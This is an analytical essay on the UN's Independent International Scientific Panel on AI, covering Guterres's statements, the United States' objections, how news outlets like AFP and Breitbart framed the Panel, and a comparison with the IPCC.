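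Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel only the scientific part of this work. *International AI institutions*, a literature review from the Legal Priorities Project, lists building scientific consensus, coordinating regulation and enforcing standards as distinct functions for separate models of institution. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies, likewise separates building scientific consensus from defining global standards, which is the civil aviation agency's job. The Panel could report that one test predicts accidents better than another, and standards bodies might then adopt the better test, but other bodies would have to write the standard and make it compulsory.

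### The agency Guterres favoured in 2023

Guterres had once wanted something much stronger than a panel. On 12 June 2023 he held a news conference about false information online. In his prepared text, published as *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), he promised an "Accord on the global governance of AI" but did not mention a new agency. In other comments to reporters, he said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

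Guterres attached a condition to his support for an agency. Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) quotes him as saying that "only member states, not the Secretariat of the United Nations, can create it". He also told reporters that the UN would do its best to be "a platform where everybody can be together", according to Lederer's *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation* (2023). He described the Global Dialogue in almost the same way in 2026. Since he had spoken of both a platform and an agency on the same day in 2023, the later description is no sign that he had changed his mind about an agency.

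Guterres went further on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as models for it. The entity's purposes would include helping countries "to establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

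Guterres made the comparison with the IPCC himself, but about a different body and two and a half years before the Panel existed. The IPCC was the mildest of his three models, and the entity he had in mind would have helped to run monitoring as well as assess research. His full texts of 4, 12 and 19 February 2026 don't mention the IPCC, and neither do the reports of what he said on 18 and 20 February. AFP made the comparison that month. In 2023, AFP's report of his Security Council speech, reproduced in ABS-CBN's *UN chief warns of AI risks to global peace*, named the other two models but left out the IPCC.

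Guterres also told the Council, in effect, that nuclear-style inspection would be hard to apply to AI. He said that powerful AI models were already available to the public, that private companies led the field, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders "leaving very little trace".

By November 2023 he was asking for less. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, Guterres (2023) warned that without "global oversight" there was a real risk of "incoherence and gaps". He asked his new advisory body to examine models of technology governance that had worked in the past, but he didn't call for an agency.

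Guterres accepted the advisory body's decision in September 2024 not to recommend an agency. *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* quotes his video message, in which he said "I fully support these recommendations" and listed all seven, including the Panel, the Dialogue and a small AI office within the UN. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who also sat on the advisory body, told reporters that an agency wasn't needed for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

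None of the five February statements mentions an agency. Guterres seems to have shelved the idea without renouncing it, and his call in November 2026 for a multilateral framework with independent oversight suggests that he still wants more than annual reports. This gives some support to the view that the Panel is a first step towards control, since Guterres promoted it and had hoped for a body that would help to run monitoring. The order of events fits that view less well, because he began with the stronger proposal and backed the weaker one after his own advisers found little interest among governments in paying for an agency. He may have accepted the Panel as a start, or he may simply have lost the argument.

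### What a Secretary-General's words can prove

Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General is the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can propose new bodies, but he can't give the Panel a power that the Assembly left out of its resolution. Even if he had told the Press Trust of India that the UN would regulate AI, the Panel would have had no means of doing it. His reported denial therefore adds very little to what is already clear from the resolution.

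His words are better evidence of his intentions, though some are more reliable than others. The United States had voted against the Panel six days before the interview appeared, and he was about to attend a summit with governments and companies whose help he wanted. An official in that position has good reason to say that the UN will not regulate AI, whether or not he would like it to. His remarks about fragmentation and technical baselines were riskier because critics could quote them, so they are probably a better guide to his hopes. They suggest that he wants the Panel to lead to closer coordination between governments and more compatible rules.

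Guterres's intentions matter where he has discretion. He drew up the list of nominees, and he can raise money for the Panel and press governments to take up its findings. But his second term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Panel's members serve until February 2029, so his successor will make those choices for most of their term.

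## What the United States objected to

Guterres's successor will also inherit a dispute with the Panel's most powerful opponent, the United States. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names and lost 117 to 2. Paraguay cast the other no vote. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The vote therefore didn't divide democracies from authoritarian states. Israel, which often sides with Washington at the UN, was one of 15 countries outside the European Union that joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel.

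Ukraine joined that statement too. It abstained only because of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, so its abstention did not indicate support for the American position. The United Nations summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, argued that AI is not part of the UN's job, that national sovereignty was at stake, that authoritarian governments could gain influence over AI, and that the UN had not chosen the panel's members openly. A person could accept any one of these objections without accepting the others.

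### Mandate and competence

Lovelace called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not to "regulate or stifle" new technology.

This objection is legally weak. Article 13 of the UN Charter tells the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation in economic, social, cultural, educational and health matters, and a summary of AI research is such a study. Human rights are also on Lovelace's own list, and one of the Panel's seven working groups covers human rights, information and democracy, as its co-chairs explained in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Her argument about peace and security was stronger, because Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the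 Panel's work, and that is the part of the subject that most plainly concerns peace and security.

American governments have sometimes treated AI as within the UN's competence. In 2024 the Biden administration led a General Assembly resolution on AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump told the Assembly in September 2025 that his government would pioneer an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. He hoped the UN could "play a constructive role" in it, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Lovelace could reply that this offer stayed within the core missions because biological weapons fall under peace and security.

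The complaint may also have been about money and attention, since the UN was short of both. Before the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, UN staff estimated some of its costs at $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026. They left out travel and could not yet estimate the cost of meetings. The United Kingdom, which supported the Panel, regretted that nobody knew the full cost. The estimated amount is too small to divert much from peacekeeping or humanitarian aid.

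### National sovereignty

Lovelace objected "with sovereignty in mind" and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", though the resolution gives the Panel no means of dictating anything.

Many of the states that voted yes guard their sovereignty closely. In its full statement for the 134 countries of the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay called for AI frameworks that uphold national sovereignty and said that impartial scientific guidance would help developing countries "foster technological autonomy" and design their own policies (Group of 77, 2026). This is a good reply to Lovelace. A health ministry with no AI specialists has to rely on the supplier's account of what a diagnostic system can do. With an independent summary of the evidence, it can make more of the decision itself.

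Spain's reply gave the US representative more grounds for her objection. Its representative said that AI makes states depend on one another, and he quoted his prime minister: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." If Spain is right, governments will have to make some decisions about AI jointly, and a country that wants complete freedom of action will have to give up some of it.

The Group of 77 also asks more of the Panel in its statement than the resolution does. The group wants assessments of the "governance" of AI as well as its risks and opportunities, and hopes the Panel's work will contribute to "global AI governance alignment". Panama went further in September 2025, when its foreign minister told the Security Council that the world urgently needed "an international regulatory framework" for AI, according to a United Nations transcript. American officials therefore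 have reason to think that some governments want the UN's work on AI to lead to binding rules. Those governments would still have to negotiate the rules, and the United States could refuse to sign.

### Authoritarian influence

Lovelace said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies open to influence from authoritarian regimes that want "controlled surveillance societies". The Panel has no authority, and nobody had asked the United States to cede any to it. But it is reasonable to worry that a government could try to influence the Panel's reports.

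China's two nationals on the Panel are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, retired from the University of Colorado. Russia and the United Arab Emirates have one member each, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Because each country is limited to two members, no government could win a vote through its own nationals.

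The Panel works by consensus, however, so a few determined members can weaken a finding without winning any vote. Maria Ressa, one of the co-chairs, told the Assembly in June 2026 that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". A government that pressured members might get a mild paragraph on police use of facial recognition where the research supported a harsh one. Ressa said the members had easily agreed across national lines on most issues. Her co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, called the Panel independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself". Both have an interest in saying so, and to check, an outsider would need to compare the report with the research behind it.

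The American government's own example of authoritarian influence involves standard-setting, which the Panel doesn't do. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government complained of Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance", as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union writes standards, and Russia told the Assembly in August 2025 that the union should play a key role in setting them for AI.

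Staying away may also increase China's influence. The Action Plan made countering that influence in international bodies a goal, but CSIS concluded that the American withdrawal from UN discussions was leaving a leadership vacuum that China seemed ready to fill.

### The choice of members

Lovelace's complaint about the "non-transparent way" the UN chose the Panel deserves the most sympathy. Guterres had named the three bodies that reviewed the candidates and given the number of applicants. Those facts show that a review took place, but they don't explain why one machine learning specialist got a seat and another did not.

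The replies on 12 February did not explain how the Panel's members had been selected. Mexico praised the "reflection and diligence" behind the selection. The Group of 77 repeated that the process should be transparent and based on merit, and credited Guterres with achieving a broad geographical spread. The EU called on the members to protect their independence, which it said would be essential to the Panel's legitimacy. The United Kingdom made a similar point about trust and asked for published procedures for the members' future work.

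The UN could answer much of this complaint by publishing how the reviewers compared candidates. Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which left some room for such a remedy. But under her argument about competence, that AI is not the UN's business, even a perfectly documented selection would not make the Panel acceptable.

### What the United States did in August 2025

Six months earlier, the United States had not blocked the same Panel. The UN's press summary for 26 August 2025 is easy to misread on this point, because it reports a lone American vote against another resolution and omits the American statement on AI. The automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), includes that statement.

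The American delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for "so ably steering this text to consensus". *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, also says the text was adopted by consensus. Under this procedure, the Assembly's president asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. The United States therefore voted neither for nor against the Panel in August 2025.

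The United States "dissociated" itself from the resolution's references to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3 and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4. A government that dissociates itself from part or all of a resolution records that it does not accept those words but lets the text pass. The US delegate described the wider programme behind the goals as "soft global governance". Argentina dissociated itself from the entire resolution, so the United States could have done the same.

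The delegate said the American position was that the Panel itself is a "non-binding international independent scientific process". This is the best evidence from the American side against the claim that the Panel is a form of global control, because it is close to Guterres's own description and came from a government that had just been through eight months of negotiations. Having the statement on record would also let American diplomats point out, if the Panel ever claimed more power, that they had never agreed to it.

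The U.S. delegate was more critical of the Global Dialogue, saying that the "common understandings" planned in paragraph 8 of the resolution were unnecessary and would hinder open and frank discussion. These understandings are the only part of the resolution that could plausibly lead to global rules.

The Panel's terms did not change between August, when the United States joined the consensus, and February, when Lovelace spoke. If they overreached the UN's mandate in February, they already did so in August. By February, however, the UN had produced a list of names that the United States could object to, and American policy had hardened.

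### Kratsios in New York and New Delhi

The United States took a harder line within a month. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes the sentence. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took it to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

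In the same week, the State Department told NBC News that the United States would "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches" that promote innovation and reflect American values. The two statements are compatible if "global governance" means direction by a central body and "international governance" covers voluntary arrangements among governments. American officials rarely explain that difference. In October the United States (2025) told a UN disarmament meeting that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive".

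In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This was broader than his September statement, in which he rejected attempts by international bodies to take control. Global governance, in the broad sense, would also include shared tests and voluntary agreements. He narrowed his meaning in the next sentence, where he warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralized control".

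Kratsios mentioned only one UN body, the Global Dialogue, which he gave as an example of forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". By then the Dialogue had held only its launch, which the United States had missed, and its first working session was five months away. He did not mention the Panel, which the Assembly had appointed eight days earlier over the United States' objection.

One passage can still be applied to the Panel. Kratsios told other countries that they could put their people first without signing up to international projects that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". A panel that binds nobody doesn't sacrifice self-determination. If it is purely symbolic, it is a waste of time but can't also be a form of control. Kratsios left out a third possibility, an international body that produces something useful and leaves governments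 free to ignore it.

He did make an argument that could be used against such a body. In his view, policy that dwells on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades. By this reasoning, a report that binds no one could still do harm if it frightened governments into passing bad laws. This is a better objection to the Panel than the charge of control, and readers can check it by seeing whether the Panel's reports give AI's benefits as much attention as its dangers.

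Kratsios offered American technology as an alternative to global governance. He announced loans and other finance for countries that buy American chips, data centres and models, along with volunteers to help install them. He also announced an initiative to develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said the United States wanted its technology to work with local languages and data "rather than imposing global standards". But CSIS notes that the executive order behind the export programme aims for worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models as well as American technology.

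A country that runs its tax office on an American AI model accepts many decisions made in California about what the model may do. That is international influence over AI, though no UN body is involved. Kratsios answered that customers choose freely and own what they buy: "They build it; it's yours." Governments are at least as free to ignore the Panel's report.

### How closely this matches the control frame

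American officials used much of the vocabulary of the control frame, but they did not make its three claims about the Panel in full.

| Claim in the control frame | Closest American statement | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel directs AI policy | The UN should not "regulate or stifle" technology | In August 2025 the United States called the Panel "non-binding" |
| The Panel expects obedience | AI governance is not for the UN "to dictate" | Lovelace spoke before the Panel had started work, so it had made no demands |
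| The Panel answers to nobody | The UN chose the members in a "non-transparent way" | The complaint is about how members got their seats, not about who can question them |

Their position is closer to the milder view that the Panel is a first step towards control. Lovelace's refusal to "cede authority" is best read as a warning about what UN bodies might become, and the statements by Panama and the Group of 77 give that warning some support.

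The American position is also broader than the control frame in that it covers rules made outside the UN. US officials have urged the European Union not to regulate AI any further, according to Nextgov. In Brussels in April 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that the EU's existing rules were pushing American companies away. Those rules come from European governments and an elected parliament, so the US cannot be objecting only to global bodies that answer to nobody. Some of its opposition seems to be to strict regulation, whoever makes it. Opposing the EU's rules also fits awkwardly with Kratsios's principle that AI governance "must be local", since a European could fairly call Europe's choice of strict rules an exercise of the self-determination he defended.

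### The Delhi Declaration and after

AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios spoke before the summit's closing statement was ready. The United States then signed that statement, the Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and the other G7 countries. A year earlier, in Paris, the United States had refused to sign the equivalent text. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points to the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" in the declaration and suggests that Washington may accept cooperation on those terms while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

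That reading fits most of the record, including the consensus of August 2025, but it does not fully explain the vote of 12 February, because the Panel is non-binding too. The declaration differs from the Panel in other ways that probably mattered. India's government drafted it, it concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI, and signing it did not mean accepting a standing body inside the UN. The signature is good evidence that the United States will join international efforts on AI alongside China, but it does not show that the United States has softened towards the Panel.

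In June 2026 Helberg described his government as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He nevertheless saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The same week, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the federal government examine new models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. By then the administration took some dangers of advanced AI seriously enough to check for them in advance, and its disagreement with the UN was more about who should do the checking.

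On 25 June, at a Washington summit of countries in Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity built around "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. He contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its own technology. More than 20 countries supported the initiative, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Lovelace had used sovereignty to mean freedom from UN interference, while Helberg used it to mean taking part in a network of trusted partners, which also involves depending on them.

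At the same summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said, "We must dispel the myth of AI global governance," which he said was developing in the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body promoted by China. "Myth" is an odd word for a threat to national sovereignty, so Landau may have meant that such governance is a false promise. That would be closer to calling the UN's efforts futile than to calling them dangerous.

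He also treated the UN's work as part of the contest with China by naming the two organisations together, the month before the Global Dialogue's first session. Brookings titled its briefing on that season's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

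## How news reports described the panel in February 2026

Guterres's speeches in New Delhi reached readers in Pakistan, Turkey, Bangladesh and South Korea through Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency whose reports other outlets reprint. Breitbart also cited AFP. When AFP changed the meaning of a sentence, the altered version could therefore appear in several countries within hours.

### From the speeches to AFP

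AFP's report of 19 February was mostly about billionaires and the $3 billion fund. Its one sentence on the Panel called it a "scientific advisory body" that would help countries make decisions about AI. The sentence is identical in two copies of the report, ARY News' *AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'* (2026). It fairly summarizes the Panel's mandate, and AFP published it the day before Breitbart's article.

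AFP was less careful with a line about guardrails. Guterres had said, "We need guardrails that preserve human agency, human oversight – and human accountability." AFP wrote that he "pressed for global guardrails to ensure oversight and accountability", adding "global" and dropping "human". Guterres was talking about people overseeing machines, but AFP's readers could easily think he wanted an international body to oversee companies. "Global" was a reasonable inference, since he had just described the Global Dialogue. But AFP did not mention the Dialogue, so its readers could not tell that the global process he had in mind was a meeting.

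On 20 February AFP put out at least three reports, which the news site SpaceDaily published. One covered Guterres's speech that morning. A longer update, SpaceDaily's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026), added the views of technology executives and others at the summit. The third covered Kratsios's speech.

| AFP report | Description of the Panel | Purpose AFP gave it |
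|---|---|---|
| 19 February, on billionaires | A scientific advisory body | Helping countries make decisions about AI |
| 20 February, on Guterres's speech | An advisory body that aims to be the IPCC of AI | "Human control" of AI, and helping governments regulate it |
| 20 February, longer update | The same | "Human control" of AI |
| 20 February, on Kratsios's speech | An advisory group with the same aim | "Human control" of AI |

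AFP called the Panel advisory in all four reports, but its description of the Panel's purpose changed overnight. The new description came from a sentence that was not about the Panel.

The American progressive site Common Dreams (2026) quoted more of the passage. Guterres said, "Science informs, but humans decide," and then, "Our goal is to make human control a technical reality—not a slogan." "Our" could mean the UN, the governments at the summit or people in general. In SpaceDaily's copy of the first report, AFP began by saying that the new panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". AFP quoted the sentence containing "our goal" further down, so an attentive reader could have noticed the difference. The two later reports left that sentence out.

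The Panel writes reports, so it can study how well people supervise AI but can't put anyone in charge of an AI system. AFP's description made it sound like an agency with practical work to do. According to UN News, Guterres gave the Panel a more modest purpose in the same speech, which was to help close "the AI knowledge gap". None of AFP's three reports used that phrase. *UN Bets on Science to Steady AI Governance* (2026), from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, described the Panel accurately in as little space, calling it a 40-member body meant to provide a "shared analytical baseline".

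### Two meanings of control

"Human control" and "centralised control" are different, and a country could have plenty of one without any of the other. When a bank's software turns down a loan, there is human control if the applicant can ask a bank employee to review the case and overrule the software. There is centralised control if an office in New York decides which software every bank in the world may use.

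In its report on Kratsios, AFP quoted his warning about "bureaucracies and centralised control" and said in the next sentence that the UN's new panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". That morning, AFP had included part of Guterres's explanation, that responsibility should never be "outsourced to an algorithm". It left this out of the Kratsios report, so Kratsios seemed to be answering a UN plan to take control of AI.

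AFP also left out the part of Kratsios's speech that would have made the dispute clearer. Just before he rejected global governance, Kratsios said that governance of AI must be local and supported "use-case and sector-specific regulation", which means separate rules for, say, medical devices and bank loans. He wanted some regulation, provided that national authorities did it. AFP instead reminded readers that Vice President JD Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" at the previous year's summit in Paris. Readers would have concluded that the UN was for regulation and the United States against it.

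### "Regulate", "discuss" and "enforceable"

AFP's first report of 20 February also said "The panel aims to help governments regulate AI", a sentence that appears in neither of the other two reports. Two days earlier, the Press Trust of India had reported that regulating AI is not the UN's role. The two statements are compatible, because in AFP's sentence governments do the regulating. Still, AFP assumed more than the Panel's mandate allows. After reading the Panel's report, a minister could pass a law, repeal one or change nothing, and "regulate" covers only some of those choices.

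The Pakistani edition of Arab News ran nearly the same text with "discuss" in place of "regulate", so that the Panel aims to help governments "discuss" AI. The change appears in both the summary at the top and the article. AFP may have issued a corrected version, or an editor at Arab News may have changed it. "Discuss" is safer than "regulate", but it describes the Global Dialogue better than the Panel, whose members assess research and write it up.

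The Nigerian broadcaster News Central TV instead made the Panel sound more like a regulator, through two changes to Guterres's wording. *UN Panel Calls for 'Human Control' of AI* (2026) says the Panel is intended to ensure that human oversight of AI "becomes practically enforceable". Guterres had spoken of a technical reality, which engineers could create by, for example, building an off switch. Enforcement requires someone with the power to punish, which the Panel lacks. The article also says that AI has outrun the world's ability to "regulate" it, where Guterres had said "govern". The rest of the article is friendly to the Panel, and nothing suggests that the writer meant to alarm anyone.

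Other outlets strengthened the language in smaller ways. Radio Algérie's *The UN Launches a Commission on "Human Control" of AI* (2026) called the Panel a "commission", a word that can mean a study group but is also the name of the EU's executive. The article later quoted Guterres on the Panel's actual task, assessing AI's effects. *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026), in the Indian newspaper The Statesman, added "global" to Guterres's phrase "science-led governance" and reported that he thought clear, evidence-based rules were essential. That made his position sound like what Kratsios had rejected, although The Statesman presented it as good sense.

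LatestLY (2026), an Indian site that carried a report by the news agency ANI, wrote that "the goal should be" human control, without attributing that goal to the Panel or anyone else. This wording is closer to the speech than AFP's.

### The mistake in Common Dreams

Outside Breitbart, the largest factual error came from Common Dreams, an outlet with the opposite politics. It reported on 20 February that the Panel "is calling for a global AI governance framework", with shared standards and ways of monitoring. The Panel had not called for anything, because it had not yet met. Its first meeting was in New York on 3 March, according to a photo caption in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Common Dreams may have confused the Panel with the advisory body that proposed it, whose 2024 report it mentions in the same sentence.

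The article shows other signs of haste. It printed the closing words of Guterres's 19 February speech and a line from the next day's speech as a single quotation. It also predicted that the United States would stay out of the summit's declaration, which the United States then signed.

Common Dreams wants more regulation of AI and Breitbart objects to UN control of it, yet both described the Panel as part of a drive for global governance. The Common Dreams article would have been poor evidence for a hostile reader who quoted it as an admission, because it named no Panel member who had called for global governance and no document that contained such a call.

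### Coverage of the vote

Some of the shifts in meaning date from the week before the summit. The Associated Press report in Newsday was mostly plain and accurate, and its first sentence gave both the overwhelming vote and the American objection. But it said that Guterres had "established the panel", when the General Assembly had established it and Guterres had only proposed the names. The difference matters to anyone worried about unelected officials, because in the Associated Press's version one official created the body and the General Assembly merely approved it.

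A Euronews article, republished by Newswav as *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, presented the Panel as a safety body, although its mandate under Resolution 79/325 covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks. The article linked the vote to departures from AI companies, including that of Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic who had warned that "the world is in peril". Readers who learned about the Panel from this article had some reason to expect an international body preoccupied with danger, which is what Kratsios would soon complain about.

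### Breitbart's claims against their sources

The table sets four of Breitbart's claims beside the nearest wording in Guterres's speeches or in AFP's reports.

| Breitbart's claim | Nearest wording in the sources | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The UN would direct AI "at its sole direction" | Guterres: the Dialogue will give "every country, and every stakeholder, a voice" | Absent |
| Experts and industry were urged to "obey directions" | Guterres: "I urge Member States, industry and civil society to contribute" | Absent |
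| An "unelected and unaccountable body" | AFP: the General Assembly "had confirmed 40 members" | "Unelected" is true of any public vote; "unaccountable" is stretched |
| The IPCC directs environmental policy, and the Panel follows it | AFP: the Panel aims to be to AI what the IPCC "is to global warming" | The comparison is supported; "directs" is absent |

The phrase "obey directions" is the furthest from anything in the sources. Guterres urged industry to help with the Panel's work. A company that sent the Panel its test results would be providing information, not following an order. AFP did not report this request in its dispatches of 19 and 20 February. The closest thing in them is a statement that Guterres called on "tech tycoons" to support the $3 billion fund, and such donations are voluntary.

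The word "direction" has a little support in Guterres's speech of 20 February, where he said that countries could align their technical baselines with guidance from the Panel and the Dialogue. The word "sole" has no support, since he opened his speech of 19 February by objecting to letting a "handful of countries" or a few billionaires decide the future of AI, and he proposed to bring more people into the decision.

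AFP's longer update also quoted a different warning about centralisation, from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He told the summit that centralising AI "in one company or country, could lead to ruin", and called for regulation "urgently". A reader worried about concentrated power could take his remark as a reason to want some international oversight, which Kratsios rejected because of the same worry.

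Breitbart's use of "unelected" is easier to understand. AFP reported only that the Assembly had "confirmed" the members. It did not mention the vote of 117 to 2, so someone relying on AFP would not have known that governments had voted on the list eight days earlier. AFP also did not mention that the appointments expire on 11 February 2029, a date given in UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

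AFP never explained what the IPCC does, so a reader who believed that it runs environmental policy would expect the Panel to run AI policy. Breitbart's article presented the IPCC that way. Dhaka Tribune's *UN touts panel for human control of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026) strengthened the comparison by adding, above AFP's text, that the new panel "mirrors" the IPCC's model. AFP had said only that the Panel was aiming for a similar role.

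Breitbart could fairly defend some of its language as opinion. People can reasonably disagree about whether a body that reports to the General Assembly is accountable, and Lovelace had made similar complaints on behalf of the American government. But that defence does not cover the claim that Guterres urged people to obey, which is false.

AFP's changes explain part of the difference between the speeches and Breitbart's article. A writer who had read only AFP would have seen a UN panel aiming for "human control", "global guardrails" and help for governments that wanted to regulate, but also the word "advisory" in every report. Breitbart itself added the claims about obedience and sole direction.

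### How common the control frame was

Among 15 outlets that covered the Panel or Guterres's visit between 18 and 23 February, only Breitbart clearly described the Panel as a means of global control. Several others overstated what the Panel would do, but none presented it as a threat to national self-government.

At least six of the 15 outlets printed AFP's text with few or no changes, so their agreement that the Panel is advisory repeats a single agency's description. Most of the articles were in English, and the set includes no television broadcasts or social media posts, which might have described the Panel quite differently.

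A set this small can't show what share of the world's coverage used either frame. It also doesn't measure how many people read each article, and Breitbart's may have had more readers than several of the others combined. The articles are poor evidence of motive too, because an article would look the same whether its editor replaced "regulate" with "discuss" to correct a mistake or to protect the UN.

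The description of the Panel as a means of global control appeared again in July, when the Panel published its preliminary report. The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026) had a subheading about "unelected globalists" who want the same power over "narratives and information" that big technology companies have. Yet the article acknowledged the authors' statement that the report makes no policy recommendations.

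The Sociable's complaint is harder to answer than Breitbart's because the writer fears the Panel's influence over what people believe. Pointing out that the Panel has no inspectors and can't impose fines doesn't refute that complaint. The Panel's founders do want it to influence what people believe about AI, or at least what governments believe. The remaining dispute is over whether the Panel would use that influence honestly.

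### What criticism and praise do to public trust

The political scientists Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested whether statements by political leaders and other elites change public opinion of international bodies. Their *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021) reports survey experiments about five organisations with almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They randomly assigned people to read messages that praised or criticised an organisation, then compared how legitimate the groups thought it was. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the message caused it.

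Criticism had more effect than praise. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than those from the international organisations themselves. It made little difference whether a message was about how an organisation takes decisions or how well it performs.

If the same pattern holds for the Panel, Guterres is badly placed to defend it. He speaks for the UN and was offering praise, while Lovelace and Kratsios were criticising UN work on AI on behalf of a national government. Supporters of the Panel might do better to have friendly governments defend it. The finding about decisions and performance suggests that Lovelace's complaint about how the UN chose the members could hurt the Panel even if its reports are excellent.

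This inference is uncertain, partly because the experiments took place before the Panel existed and so did not test opinions of it. Dellmuth and Tallberg also compared governments, civil society groups and international organisations as messengers, not partisan news sites. Finally, many of Breitbart's readers may already have distrusted the UN, in which case another critical article could have lowered their trust only slightly.

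Common Dreams wrote that majorities in "poll after poll" want more AI regulation, but that doesn't mean they would trust the Panel, since a person can want strict rules from Congress and none from the UN. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing one group AFP's sentence of 19 February about an advisory body and another group Breitbart's description, then asking both how much they would trust a report by the Panel.

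## What the comparison with the climate panel shows

Breitbart's claim that the IPCC directs environmental policy is fairly easy to check, because the IPCC has published reports since 1990 and governments have responded to them in public. AFP's comparison of the Panel with the IPCC also needs checking, because the two bodies have almost the same mandate but governments own and run the IPCC and do not run the Panel.

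### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, not scientists. It does no research of its own, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers. Their three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of cutting emissions. The governments elect a Bureau of climate experts to lead the work for one cycle of five to seven years. The IPCC has completed six full assessments, the latest in 2023.

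A report begins with an outline, which the governments must approve. They sometimes argue over single terms. According to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly account of the procedure, some have opposed the phrase "fossil fuel", in part because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members then nominate authors, as EnviroNews Nigeria reported from an IPCC session in Lima, and the Bureau chooses among the nominees. Scientists can be chosen even if their own government nominates nobody. The United States nominated no authors for the current cycle, but 55 authors from American institutions are taking part because other organisations nominated them (Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026)).

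The authors draft the chapters on their own, and three rounds of review follow. Outside experts comment first, then experts and governments together, then governments alone.

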